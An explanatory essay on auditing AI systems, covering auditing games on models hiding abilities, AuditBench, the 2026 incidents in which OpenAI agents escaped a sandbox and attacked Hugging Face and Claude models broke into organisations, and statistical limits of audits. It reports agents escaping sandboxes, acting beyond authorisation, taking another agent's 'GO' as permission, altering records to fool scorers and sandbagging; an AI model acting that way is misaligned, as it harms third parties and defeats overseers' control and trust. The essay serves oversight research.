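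After 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, the auditors said that four of the five models were hiding their abilities. They were wrong about three of those four, and the one model they cleared was in fact hiding its abilities. They therefore classified one model correctly, while flipping a coin for each would have got two or three right on average. After another 80 hours, and with permission to retrain the models, they recognised the case they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

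Retraining solved part of the problem. Training a model on a single correct answer from the relevant test fully restored any ability it had been hiding. Models that weren't hiding anything sometimes improved too, so the auditors couldn't treat improvement as proof of hiding. But a developer could give every model this training before testing it, as a standard precaution, which would help even though auditors can't reliably detect hiding. The training worked only when the example came from the same task as the test, so the developer would still have to know which abilities to test.

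### Automated auditors

Human teams are too slow to examine many models, so researchers have started to use AI agents as auditors. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested such an agent on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty in international politics, and each trained not to admit to it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

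The table below gives the success rates. The last column is an illustration, not a result of the study. It assumes that an observer starts out 50% confident that a model has a hidden flaw, and that the auditor reports nothing if it fails to identify the flaw and never raises a false alarm.

| What the AI auditor could use | Runs that identified the behaviour | Belief that a flaw exists after the auditor finds none |
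|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% | 39% |
| Chat and results from a fixed set of test scenarios | 30.9% | 41% |
| Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% | 30% |
| The same tool, on the easiest group of models | 86.6% | 12% |

The fixed scenarios came from Petri, a program that turns written instructions into test conversations. The researchers ran 106 of its standard instructions on each model and gave the agent the most concerning results. With these results, the agent identified one planted behaviour, deferring too much to users, in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17. But its successes on a behaviour related to animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 to 37. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. The agent may have spent time on Petri's results that it would otherwise have spent exploring. A human auditor with a long checklist could have the same problem.

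The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internal workings did less well, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. This seems to conflict with the argument for deeper access, but such access is useful only if the auditor knows what to do with it. The agent often failed to use a tool properly or couldn't tell useful evidence from noise. None of the tools gave it the training data, which had helped the human teams in the earlier game.

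*AuditBench* can't measure a false-alarm rate, because every model in it has a planted behaviour. A successful run could also include nine wrong guesses and one right one, and in a real audit nobody would know which to believe. False alarms become a serious problem if flaws are rare. If one model in 100 had a hidden flaw, and an auditor identified 58% of flawed models but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, only about one in ten of its warnings would be correct. A developer that had investigated several false warnings might start to ignore later ones.

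Researchers therefore need to include harmless models. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI auditor gave risk scores from 0 to 10 to models deliberately retrained to be harmful and to models with harmless retraining. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. Researchers can use these scores to see how many harmless models a given cut-off would flag. A cut-off of 3 would catch more harmful models than a cut-off of 8, but it would also raise more false alarms.

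### How much a clean result is worth

A clean result never proves that no flaw remains. In the *AuditBench* illustration, a clean result from the auditor with the best tool lowers an observer's estimate of the chance of a hidden flaw from 50% to 30%. That is useful information, but it would be a poor basis for a certificate. Estimating how many flaws a test has missed is a separate problem.

Repeating the test may not help much. The agent with only chat identified the animal-welfare behaviour in 94% of runs but the excessive deference in only 27%. If each run had an independent 27% chance of success, five runs would find the deference at least once about 79% of the time. But the agent may find it easily in some models and never in others, in which case a developer could do many more runs without learning about the models where the method doesn't work. A different team or tool would probably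 help more than extra runs.

The result also depends on who carries out the test and under what conditions. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's release. According to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), what an automated auditor gets out of a model can depend on the context it receives. An auditor who finds nothing should therefore report the team's skills, time and access, as well as what it tried. A strong team's failure to find a flaw is better evidence of safety than a weak team's, but a flaw that an untrained person can find is more alarming than one that only experts can.

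Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, because training a fairly specific behaviour into a model can leave traces. In *AuditBench*, the easiest models to audit had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations were harder to audit, especially after stronger training against confession, and the best tool lost most of its advantage on them. The 86.6% in the table is therefore a poor guide to real audits.

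Natural flaws could also be easier to find. Taylor and colleagues point out that their red team was trying to defeat the auditors, so its models may have been harder to catch than ones that learned by accident to hide their abilities. For example, auditors might detect deception that a model plans in its written reasoning. On the other hand, the password-protected models regained their abilities after training on one example, while a model with its own reasons for hiding them might resist. The study had ten models across a trial game and the main one, and only one team of auditors, so the researchers could not estimate a reliable detection rate even for planted flaws.

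## What the AI incidents of 2026 say about audit checklists

Several times in 2026, AI models broke into other organisations' computers while developers or their contractors were testing the models. OpenAI and Anthropic already held security certificates, so their incidents are a rough test of the checklists then in force. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's Claude models broke into several organisations during tests built by the contractor Irregular. Models from Meta and Google also entered other companies' systems during tests that Irregular ran, and an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal.

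### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) without the safeguards used in its public products, because those would have hidden the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used previously unknown flaws in a shared software service to reach the internet. They then found login credentials that other people had exposed online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

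In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and getting onto the internet against the rules. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the alert to the evaluation but advised that the evaluation need not stop. On 5 July, they discovered agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

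### Claude and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations, starting in April. The models were doing exercises that involved retrieving hidden information from a fictional target. They had been told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open.

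Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. In one case, the Mythos 5 model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the Python package repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that led to a break-in. An auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. But trying to open an outside web page from inside the affected environments would have shown immediately that they were not isolated. A checklist item such as "the test environment is isolated" is therefore useful only if the auditor tests the isolation instead of reading about it or sampling past runs.

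### Certificates and their scope

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists the company's SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 coverage by product. It is dated a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, according to OpenAI's trust page. That period includes the warnings in May and June but ends before the attack.

OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data or its products. An auditor could therefore have correctly concluded that the controls protecting customers worked, even while agents were misusing the research systems, which the certificates did not cover.

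In July, Anthropic listed ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certifications and SOC 2 Type I and Type II reports for its commercial products. Schellman, an accredited certification body, had issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, according to Anthropic's announcement at the time. Anthropic's case therefore differs from that of LiteLLM, whose former compliance provider, Delve, allegedly fabricated evidence.

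| Question | OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Claude models in Irregular's tests |
|---|---|---|
| What did the developer hold? | SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001; unclear for ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Which familiar items cover the safeguards that failed? | Network separation, access rights, monitoring and incident response | Network separation, monitoring and suppliers' security |
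| Was the test environment in the audit's scope? | Probably not, since the published scope lists products | Probably not, since the certificates are for commercial products and a contractor built the environment |
| What was new? | The actor and the combination of steps; agents also found a new route after repairs | The actor, but not the techniques |
| Would a wider audit have found the weakness? | Some of it | Probably, if the auditor had tested the connection |

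The answers about scope are inferences from the companies' public pages, and the full audit documents should settle them. The items in the second row are among ISO/IEC 27001's reference controls, though a company does not have to adopt them all.

### Controls that did not reach the test environments

Anthropic's security work is the best evidence that auditors should have looked in more places. In April, the company began a campaign to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run in outside companies' environments.

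Anthropic had the right control on its own clusters, but its models had an open connection at a contractor, Irregular. An auditor who applied the same checklist item to Irregular could have closed that gap without predicting what Claude would do there. Since several developers used Irregular, one audit of its test environments might have protected them all.

OpenAI's research systems also had familiar weaknesses. Many workloads shared one set of credentials for the software service. On 19 July, after the attack on Hugging Face, agents exploited a recently published operating-system flaw to get further into OpenAI's own network. Access control and timely security updates are both Cyber Essentials controls.

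OpenAI also had safeguards that it did not use in these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these evaluations. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off safeguards that would have stopped the models from attempting the tasks, but that reason does not apply to a monitor that only alerts staff when an agent attacks something outside the test.

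A wider audit would still have given less protection at OpenAI than at Anthropic. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and an auditor would probably have accepted the results, but the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about. After OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found, the agents needed only about two days to find another way out.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which helps explain why the earlier validation was a poor guide. If each agent had a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 1% in a validation exercise with 100 attempts and about 63% with 10,000 agents. The agents could also share discoveries, so one agent's success could help many others.

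### The developer's own model as the attacker

Anthropic admits that a cybersecurity test containing only fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real. That conclusion is sensible if the main worry is what an intruder could steal. A company could have included such a test environment in its ISO/IEC 27001 audit, rated the risk as low and applied few controls, and the auditor might have found no fault with the risk assessment.

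The narrow scope and the missing actor are therefore hard to separate. Companies had little reason to put a test environment in scope if they worried only about attackers breaking into it and did not consider that the model under test might itself act as an attacker and escape.

Specialists had already anticipated that AI agents might misbehave. OpenAI had designed some of its network controls to prevent unauthorised outgoing traffic during model training and testing. In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, The Decoder reported that METR's recent *Frontier Risk Report* had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. OpenAI had less warning that agents would work together. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

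The security standards could therefore have included an item on misbehaving agents before July. They lacked one more because standards are revised slowly than because people in the field failed to foresee the problem. An item based on earlier incidents might have covered a single agent that strayed from its task, but probably not hundreds of agents sharing stolen credentials.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute more strongly supports the view that the actor was the main gap. The institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Its testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so an auditor would have found no accidental connection to close. The useful safeguards would have been clear limits on what the model could do online and a monitor able to stop it.

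A wider audit scope would probably have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's tests. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. At OpenAI, in addition to having a wider scope, auditors would have had to ask what many capable agents might do to the sandbox, not just whether it had passed its tests.

### Would the items have prompted anyone at the time?

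A matching checklist item is easy to find after an incident. If each of ISO/IEC 27001's 93 reference controls had an independent 5% chance of seeming relevant to any given break-in, at least one would seem relevant about 99% of the time. The match between "network separation" and both cases is therefore weak evidence that an auditor would have recorded a failure beforehand.

OpenAI's response to its early warnings is a fairer test of checklists. Suppose an auditor had visited on 7 July with an ordinary incident-response checklist. Staff had investigated the alert of 27 June and made a decision. After finding the more serious compromise on 5 July, they had opened a security incident, taken the service offline, revoked credentials and told the software's maker about the flaw. The auditor could have ticked every item, and the agents would still have been back on the internet the next day.

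The leaders who handled the July incident did not know why the agents' messages to each other mattered, although another team in the company had seen such activity in May. An auditor might have found this gap by asking when staff had to report strange model behaviour and who could stop an evaluation. But someone first had to see strange behaviour as a security matter, and that is easier to recommend now than it was in May.

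Ordinary questions could still have helped at Anthropic. Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked the company whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. A security auditor could have asked these questions years earlier without knowing anything about AI. Casar (2026) complained in September that Anthropic had not answered, though the company had already acknowledged that more thorough reviews of network logs or transcripts could have helped.

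### What METR and Redwood found

During their visits to OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers studied how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

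Many agents had tasks that may have been impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Some agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

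A security checklist is unlikely to have covered whether every task in a test had a solution, or how agents treated instructions from other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Access-control items cover who can log in to a system, but this agent accepted permission from another agent that had no authority to give it.

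The investigators also found that agents had altered the records that auditors use as evidence. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the agents' record of some actions did not match what they had done. All the alterations METR saw were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. METR could not rule out that it had missed larger ones.

OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. The two organisations may mean different records, but the difference matters to an auditor because confirming that a company keeps logs is not enough if the agents can change them. The auditor would need to compare at least some logs with a record that the agents could not access.

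METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. A conventional security audit would focus on those questions, so METR's investigation could not replace one. OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main technical findings.

METR's independence also had limits. It took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had influenced some judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

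### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models. It largely withdrew that explanation in its later alignment assessment, a review of whether the models had behaved as intended. Anthropic had relied too much on the models' statements that they were in a simulation.

The researchers tested those statements by restarting Mythos 5 at different points in the incident and changing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

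An auditor who accepted the July explanation might have added only an item to check network connections. That item would have addressed the open connection but not the model's willingness to attack real systems when it found one. It would have been worth adding, though, because Anthropic still believes that isolation would have prevented these incidents.

While gathering transcripts in August for an outside investigation by METR, Anthropic staff found a set that the company's first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents for an initial eight weeks.

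Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. None had combined a cybersecurity task with no legitimate solution and mixed signals about whether the environment was real. These tests measured the model's behaviour much more directly than a SOC 2 or ISO audit would, so this kind of omission is not limited to checklists. Even experts looking for bad behaviour have to think of the circumstances that might bring it out.

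### New rules after the incidents

Anthropic responded partly by writing a checklist that outside organisations must now commit to if they test its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards. By default, tests should run without internet access, and testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that each task has a solution, state what is out of bounds and monitor runs as they happen.

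Some of these rules are closely modelled on the recent failures. Checking that tasks have solutions removes one reason for agents to look for them elsewhere, but it won't help if an agent misbehaves for a different reason. A monitor that can end a run can stop more kinds of misconduct, provided that it detects them.

OpenAI added separate layers of network isolation, so that one compromised service should not give access to the internet. It also began monitoring the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. In June, staff let the evaluation continue. Now, after the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule could help against an unlisted threat because staff do not have to understand the danger before they pause the activity.

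Both companies tried their new monitors on the old incidents. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from that attack to improve its monitoring, so this is weak evidence about how the system would handle a different attack.

Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents. A separate set of monitors, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. An auditor who only checked that both kinds of monitor were running would not have found this weakness.

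Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated, so the results may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic has added tests for this behaviour to its pre-release checks and expects that other gaps remain.

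## Whether protection against unknown threats can be measured at all

Anthropic expects that its tests still have gaps, but it can't list the ones nobody has found. John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that advanced technologies always have such gaps. His *Anatomy of a Disaster* (2010) describes "epistemic accidents", which happen because engineers relied on a reasonable belief that was wrong. If he is right, no audit can rule out every accident, and it is unclear what an audit could measure about the ones it can't rule out.

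### Accidents that follow from reasonable beliefs

In April 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant fell to her death, but the pilots landed the plane. Boeing had prepared for metal fatigue. Straps divided the aircraft's skin into small panels, so that a tear would open one panel and release the air safely, and the design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised part of a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number planned for an aircraft's life, without producing a major crack.

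The test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, but the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, flew in salty air and had gaps between its metal sheets where the glue had not bonded. Salt water corroded the metal, and tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had believed no crack could grow that much between two inspections, so inspectors had little reason to worry about tiny ones.

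In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that better testing can't fully solve this problem, because every test simplifies the world. Downer gives the example of jet engines, which the Federal Aviation Administration tests by firing freshly killed birds into them from a cannon. Experts still disagree about what kind of bird to use, how many, and how fast to fire them. Somebody has to decide which features of a real collision matter, and no further test can prove they thought of them all. An evaluator who builds a fictional company for an AI agent to attack has to make the same kind of decision.

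Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, also argued that some accidents are unavoidable, but he blamed the way a system's parts interact. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect or can't see. In a tightly coupled system, the effects spread quickly and automatically, so people have little time to step in. Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a blocked filter, closed backup valves, a hidden warning light and a faulty relief valve combined to cause a partial meltdown. Each fault was minor, and engineers could not have studied every combination of such faults.

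Perrow (2011) concludes in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that some complex systems are "just too dangerous to exist". Fukushima is a questionable example of an unpredictable disaster, since the plant's operator had calculated how high the waves could be three years earlier. The attack on Hugging Face would also be a questionable example, because OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May and June.

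Both arguments give good reasons to think that some accidents will escape any audit, but neither shows how many. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, result from organisational errors. He also expects some readers to explain the Aloha accident differently, and the official investigation criticised the airline's maintenance. An audit that prevented only avoidable accidents could still save many lives, but the auditor could not say how likely the remaining accidents were.

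### Risk, uncertainty and limiting the damage

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight explains why such a figure may be impossible to calculate. He uses "risk" for cases in which people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. He gives the example of champagne makers, who can't tell which bottles will burst but know roughly what share will, so they can treat the loss as an ordinary cost. He uses "uncertainty" for situations so unusual that nobody can form a group of similar cases.

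A novel threat seems to be a clear case of uncertainty. Knight accepted that people still assign probabilities in such cases, as the earlier pass-rate calculation did with its 50% starting belief. But such a number is an opinion that no record of similar cases can confirm. Knight also thought that even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when people group them by almost any similarity. New attacks may therefore have enough in common to be partly predictable, and most attempts to measure protection against them rely on this.

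People who doubt that anyone can certify safety often recommend limiting the damage from accidents instead. Downer points out that a 1957 American study examined the consequences of a major reactor accident, but that officials lost interest in those consequences after a 1975 study judged such accidents extremely unlikely. After that, evacuation plans assumed small leaks, and at the time of Fukushima the US regulator's fallout models reached only 50 miles. He suggests that regulators again study the consequences of accidents as well as their likelihood.

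Perrow, in *The Next Catastrophe*, recommends making targets smaller. A chemical plant that stores less chlorine can release less of it, whether the cause is a terrorist, a storm or a careless worker. According to *Risky business*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Perrow thinks this kind of prevention is much more promising than response and recovery. Knight's list of ways to deal with uncertainty included spreading losses among many people and avoiding the most uncertain activities.

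An AI developer could follow Perrow's advice by keeping fewer copies of its model weights, or by running fewer agents on one shared service. An auditor could measure the result by taking over one account and recording everything that account can reach. This would give a rough limit on the damage an attacker could do with the account, without anyone predicting how the attacker would get it. The test would not cover a threat that needs no account, such as a harmful tendency in a model that the developer sells to millions of customers.

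### Freezing a defence and testing it later

Antivirus laboratories used retrospective tests to check products against threats that the makers had never seen. A laboratory stopped updating a product on a fixed date, then ran it against malicious software that appeared afterwards. Virus Bulletin, a British security magazine, added such a test to its regular reviews in 2009. It used samples from the three weeks before the cut-off date and the week after, so readers could see how much worse each product did against later threats. The Austrian laboratory AV-Comparatives also counted false alarms in its retrospective tests, because a product could stop every new threat by blocking all software.

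Real criminals supplied the threats in these tests, so the tests did not depend on a tester's imagination. But most malicious software that appears in any week is a modified version of something older, which makes it the least novel kind of new threat. Criminals also test new software against popular antivirus products before releasing it, so an obscure product can look better than it would if it had more users. Later products relied more on online databases, which a frozen copy can't use in the normal way. A good result supports a claim about the threats of one period. Extending that claim to next year requires assuming that next year's threats will be new in similar ways.

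Machine-learning researchers have invented unfamiliar attacks to test defences. They often train an image classifier to resist small changes to an image's pixels and then test it on the same kind of change. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang and colleagues (2019) created other attacks, such as artificial fog and snow designed to cause mistakes. They compared each classifier's accuracy under an attack with that of classifiers trained against the same attack, so that a very strong attack would not make every defence look equally bad. Training against one attack, or even several, did not make classifiers robust to attacks that were not used in training.

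Later results were more encouraging. In 2020, Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi trained classifiers against a much broader set of changes, defined using an approximate measure of what people can see. These classifiers did considerably better than earlier ones against several attacks they had not been trained on. In 2023, an enlarged team expanded the original work by Kang and colleagues to 18 new attacks and found that the usual robustness scores did not capture protection against unforeseen attacks, but that some training methods improved that protection. So researchers could measure how well protection carried over to attacks outside the training. However, once researchers publish a set of unforeseen attacks, developers can train against it, and it becomes another list of known threats.

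Researchers could test an audit standard much as Frame and colleagues tested the regulator's old mortgage model by running it on the housing crash. They would use audit records from 2019 to score several hundred companies on each item of an old edition, such as the 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. People who had not seen the scores would then sort the companies' later incidents into those that the old edition covered and those it did not. If high-scoring companies had fewer incidents that the old edition did not cover than similar low-scoring companies, that would be evidence that the standard also protected against unlisted threats.

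Such a study would need many companies. Suppose 20 of 200 low-scoring companies had an incident the checklist didn't cover, compared with 10 of 200 high-scoring ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. There are far fewer frontier AI developers. If three of ten developers had such an incident, the probability that all three would be among the five lowest scorers by chance would be one in 12.

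Companies with good monitoring notice more of their incidents, which could hide the benefit of a high score. Researchers could reduce this problem by counting only incidents that victims or other outsiders discovered. They would have to wait years for a result, and by then auditors would probably be using a newer edition of the checklist. The study could still show whether such standards tend to protect against later threats, which nobody knows yet.

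### Three hundred trials without a failure

If a red team attacks a safeguard 300 times and never gets past it, then by the rule of three the safeguard's failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A safeguard that failed 1% of the time would have a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, of surviving 300 independent attacks, and one with a higher failure rate would be less likely to survive. In general, when no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of attacks.

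This limit applies only to attacks like those the red team tried. If the team used ten techniques 30 times each, and each technique either always works or never works, the 300 attempts count as only ten trials. The table shows how much this and other departures from the ideal case change the limit.

| What the red team tried, without success | Highest plausible failure rate in real use |
|---|---|
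| 300 independent attacks, typical of real ones | 1% |
| 300 typical attacks, but 5% of real ones are of a new kind | 6% |
| Ten techniques, 30 times each | 26% |
| 300 typical attacks, but the real attacker always uses a new kind | 100% |

The second and fourth rows assume that the new kind of attack might always succeed. The 5% is a guess, because nobody knows what share of future attacks will be new. An auditor can still report that a safeguard withstood 300 attacks and say what kinds they were. The 1% limit would be useful to a reader mainly worried about those kinds.

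Even for familiar failures, a test can require more trials than anyone could run. Critical systems on airliners are supposed to run for a billion hours, on average, before they fail. Downer cites a calculation that demonstrating this would take more than 114,000 years of testing without a failure. Under the rule of three, 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

Yet airliners do seem to be about as reliable as regulators predict. Downer's explanation is that regulators rely less on tests than they claim. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so regulators can judge a new model by how its predecessors performed over many millions of flights. Concorde had a radically new design and a much shorter flight record. It crashed once in about 50,000 flights, which made it roughly ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. An AI model that differs greatly from its predecessor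 and has been in use for only a few months is more like Concorde than like the latest version of an old airliner.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Two teams that look for flaws separately can estimate how many they both missed. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half the marked fish turn up in a second catch, that catch probably contains about half the fish in the lake.

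Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in an AI system and another finds 15, with ten in common. The second team found half of the flaws the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes the estimated total 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain unfound. If they had only three in common, the second team would have found just 15% of the flaws the first team found, and the estimated total would be 100.

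| Flaws in common | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated number unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| 4 | 31 | 75 | 44 |
| 3 | 32 | 100 | 68 |
| 2 | 33 | 150 | 117 |

The estimate is very imprecise when the teams find few of the same flaws, because one more or one fewer shared flaw can change the total by dozens. Knowing that many flaws probably remain is still useful, because a developer that had repaired all 32 known flaws might otherwise have thought the work was nearly finished.

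The method can't count flaws that neither team can conceive of. If there were another 200 flaws that people could find only with a technique nobody has invented, the two teams would still find the same flaws as before, and the estimate would not change.

Flaws that are merely hard to find cause a similar error. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 80 hard ones, each of which it finds 5% of the time. Each team would find about 22 flaws, with about 16 in common, so the estimate would be about 30 instead of 100. Two auditors with the same training, or two copies of the same AI model, will tend to produce estimates that are too low in this way because the same flaws are easy for both. If teams divide the work, they will have few flaws in common even if together they have found nearly everything, so the estimate will be too high.

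When teams search the same system in the same way, finding few of the same flaws is therefore a good reason to keep looking, while finding many of the same flaws is only weak evidence that few remain. Researchers could use the planted flaws in auditing games to check how far estimates based on this overlap fall short.

### Timing the response to a surprise

An auditor can also measure how a developer responds when its safeguards fail. Outsiders would prepare a surprise, such as an AI agent's account that starts sending encrypted files to an unknown server one night. They would record how long the staff took to notice the problem, contain it and repair the cause. Outsiders should choose the surprise because a developer's own exercises will tend to cover what it already expects.

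A short response time may carry over to new threats better than a safeguard against one particular attack, because staff can often contain a problem before they understand it. Response times can have a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI, for example, did not link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents until nine days after the attack began.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured the speed of repair by how many examples of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, a defence needed before it could block similar ones. After one example of each strategy, their best method reduced the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240. For jailbreaks that differed more from the examples, the factor was more than 15. This is good evidence that some defences can adapt quickly to new attacks. But they can adapt only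 after someone notices a successful jailbreak, and they don't undo any harm it has already caused.

A fast response counts as protection, rather than only recovery, if it comes before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose a thief needs ten hours to copy a developer's model weights. The security team can protect the weights by cutting off the connection after seven hours, but if it takes twelve, it can only investigate the theft.

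Average containment times can hide failures. If containment takes five hours in nine exercises and 40 in the tenth, the average is 8.5 hours, but the thief would have succeeded once in ten attempts. An auditor should therefore report how often staff acted in time. The auditor should also count false alarms, because a team could get excellent times by disconnecting everything at any sign of trouble.

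The times also provide little information about surprises that go unnoticed, as the first of Claude's break-ins did for months. Results from an exercise with an obvious warning sign would overstate how well a developer could respond to a model that hides its actions. Outsiders can make the signs fainter with each exercise and record how faint they are when staff stop noticing them, but they can only use signs they have thought of.

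Recovery helps a lot when a company can restore its files from backups or replace stolen passwords. It can't retrieve model weights that a thief has copied, or bring back people who have died. Knight made a related point about uncertainty in business. He thought sensible people rarely treat a decision as completely isolated, because gains and losses tend to even out over many decisions. But he made an exception for decisions that risk a person's life or whole fortune.

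A permanent loss of control over an advanced AI system would be an exception of that kind. To judge whether a measured response time was good enough, an auditor would have to know how long people would have to stop the system after the first visible sign. The auditor could only guess at this, because such a catastrophe has never happened.
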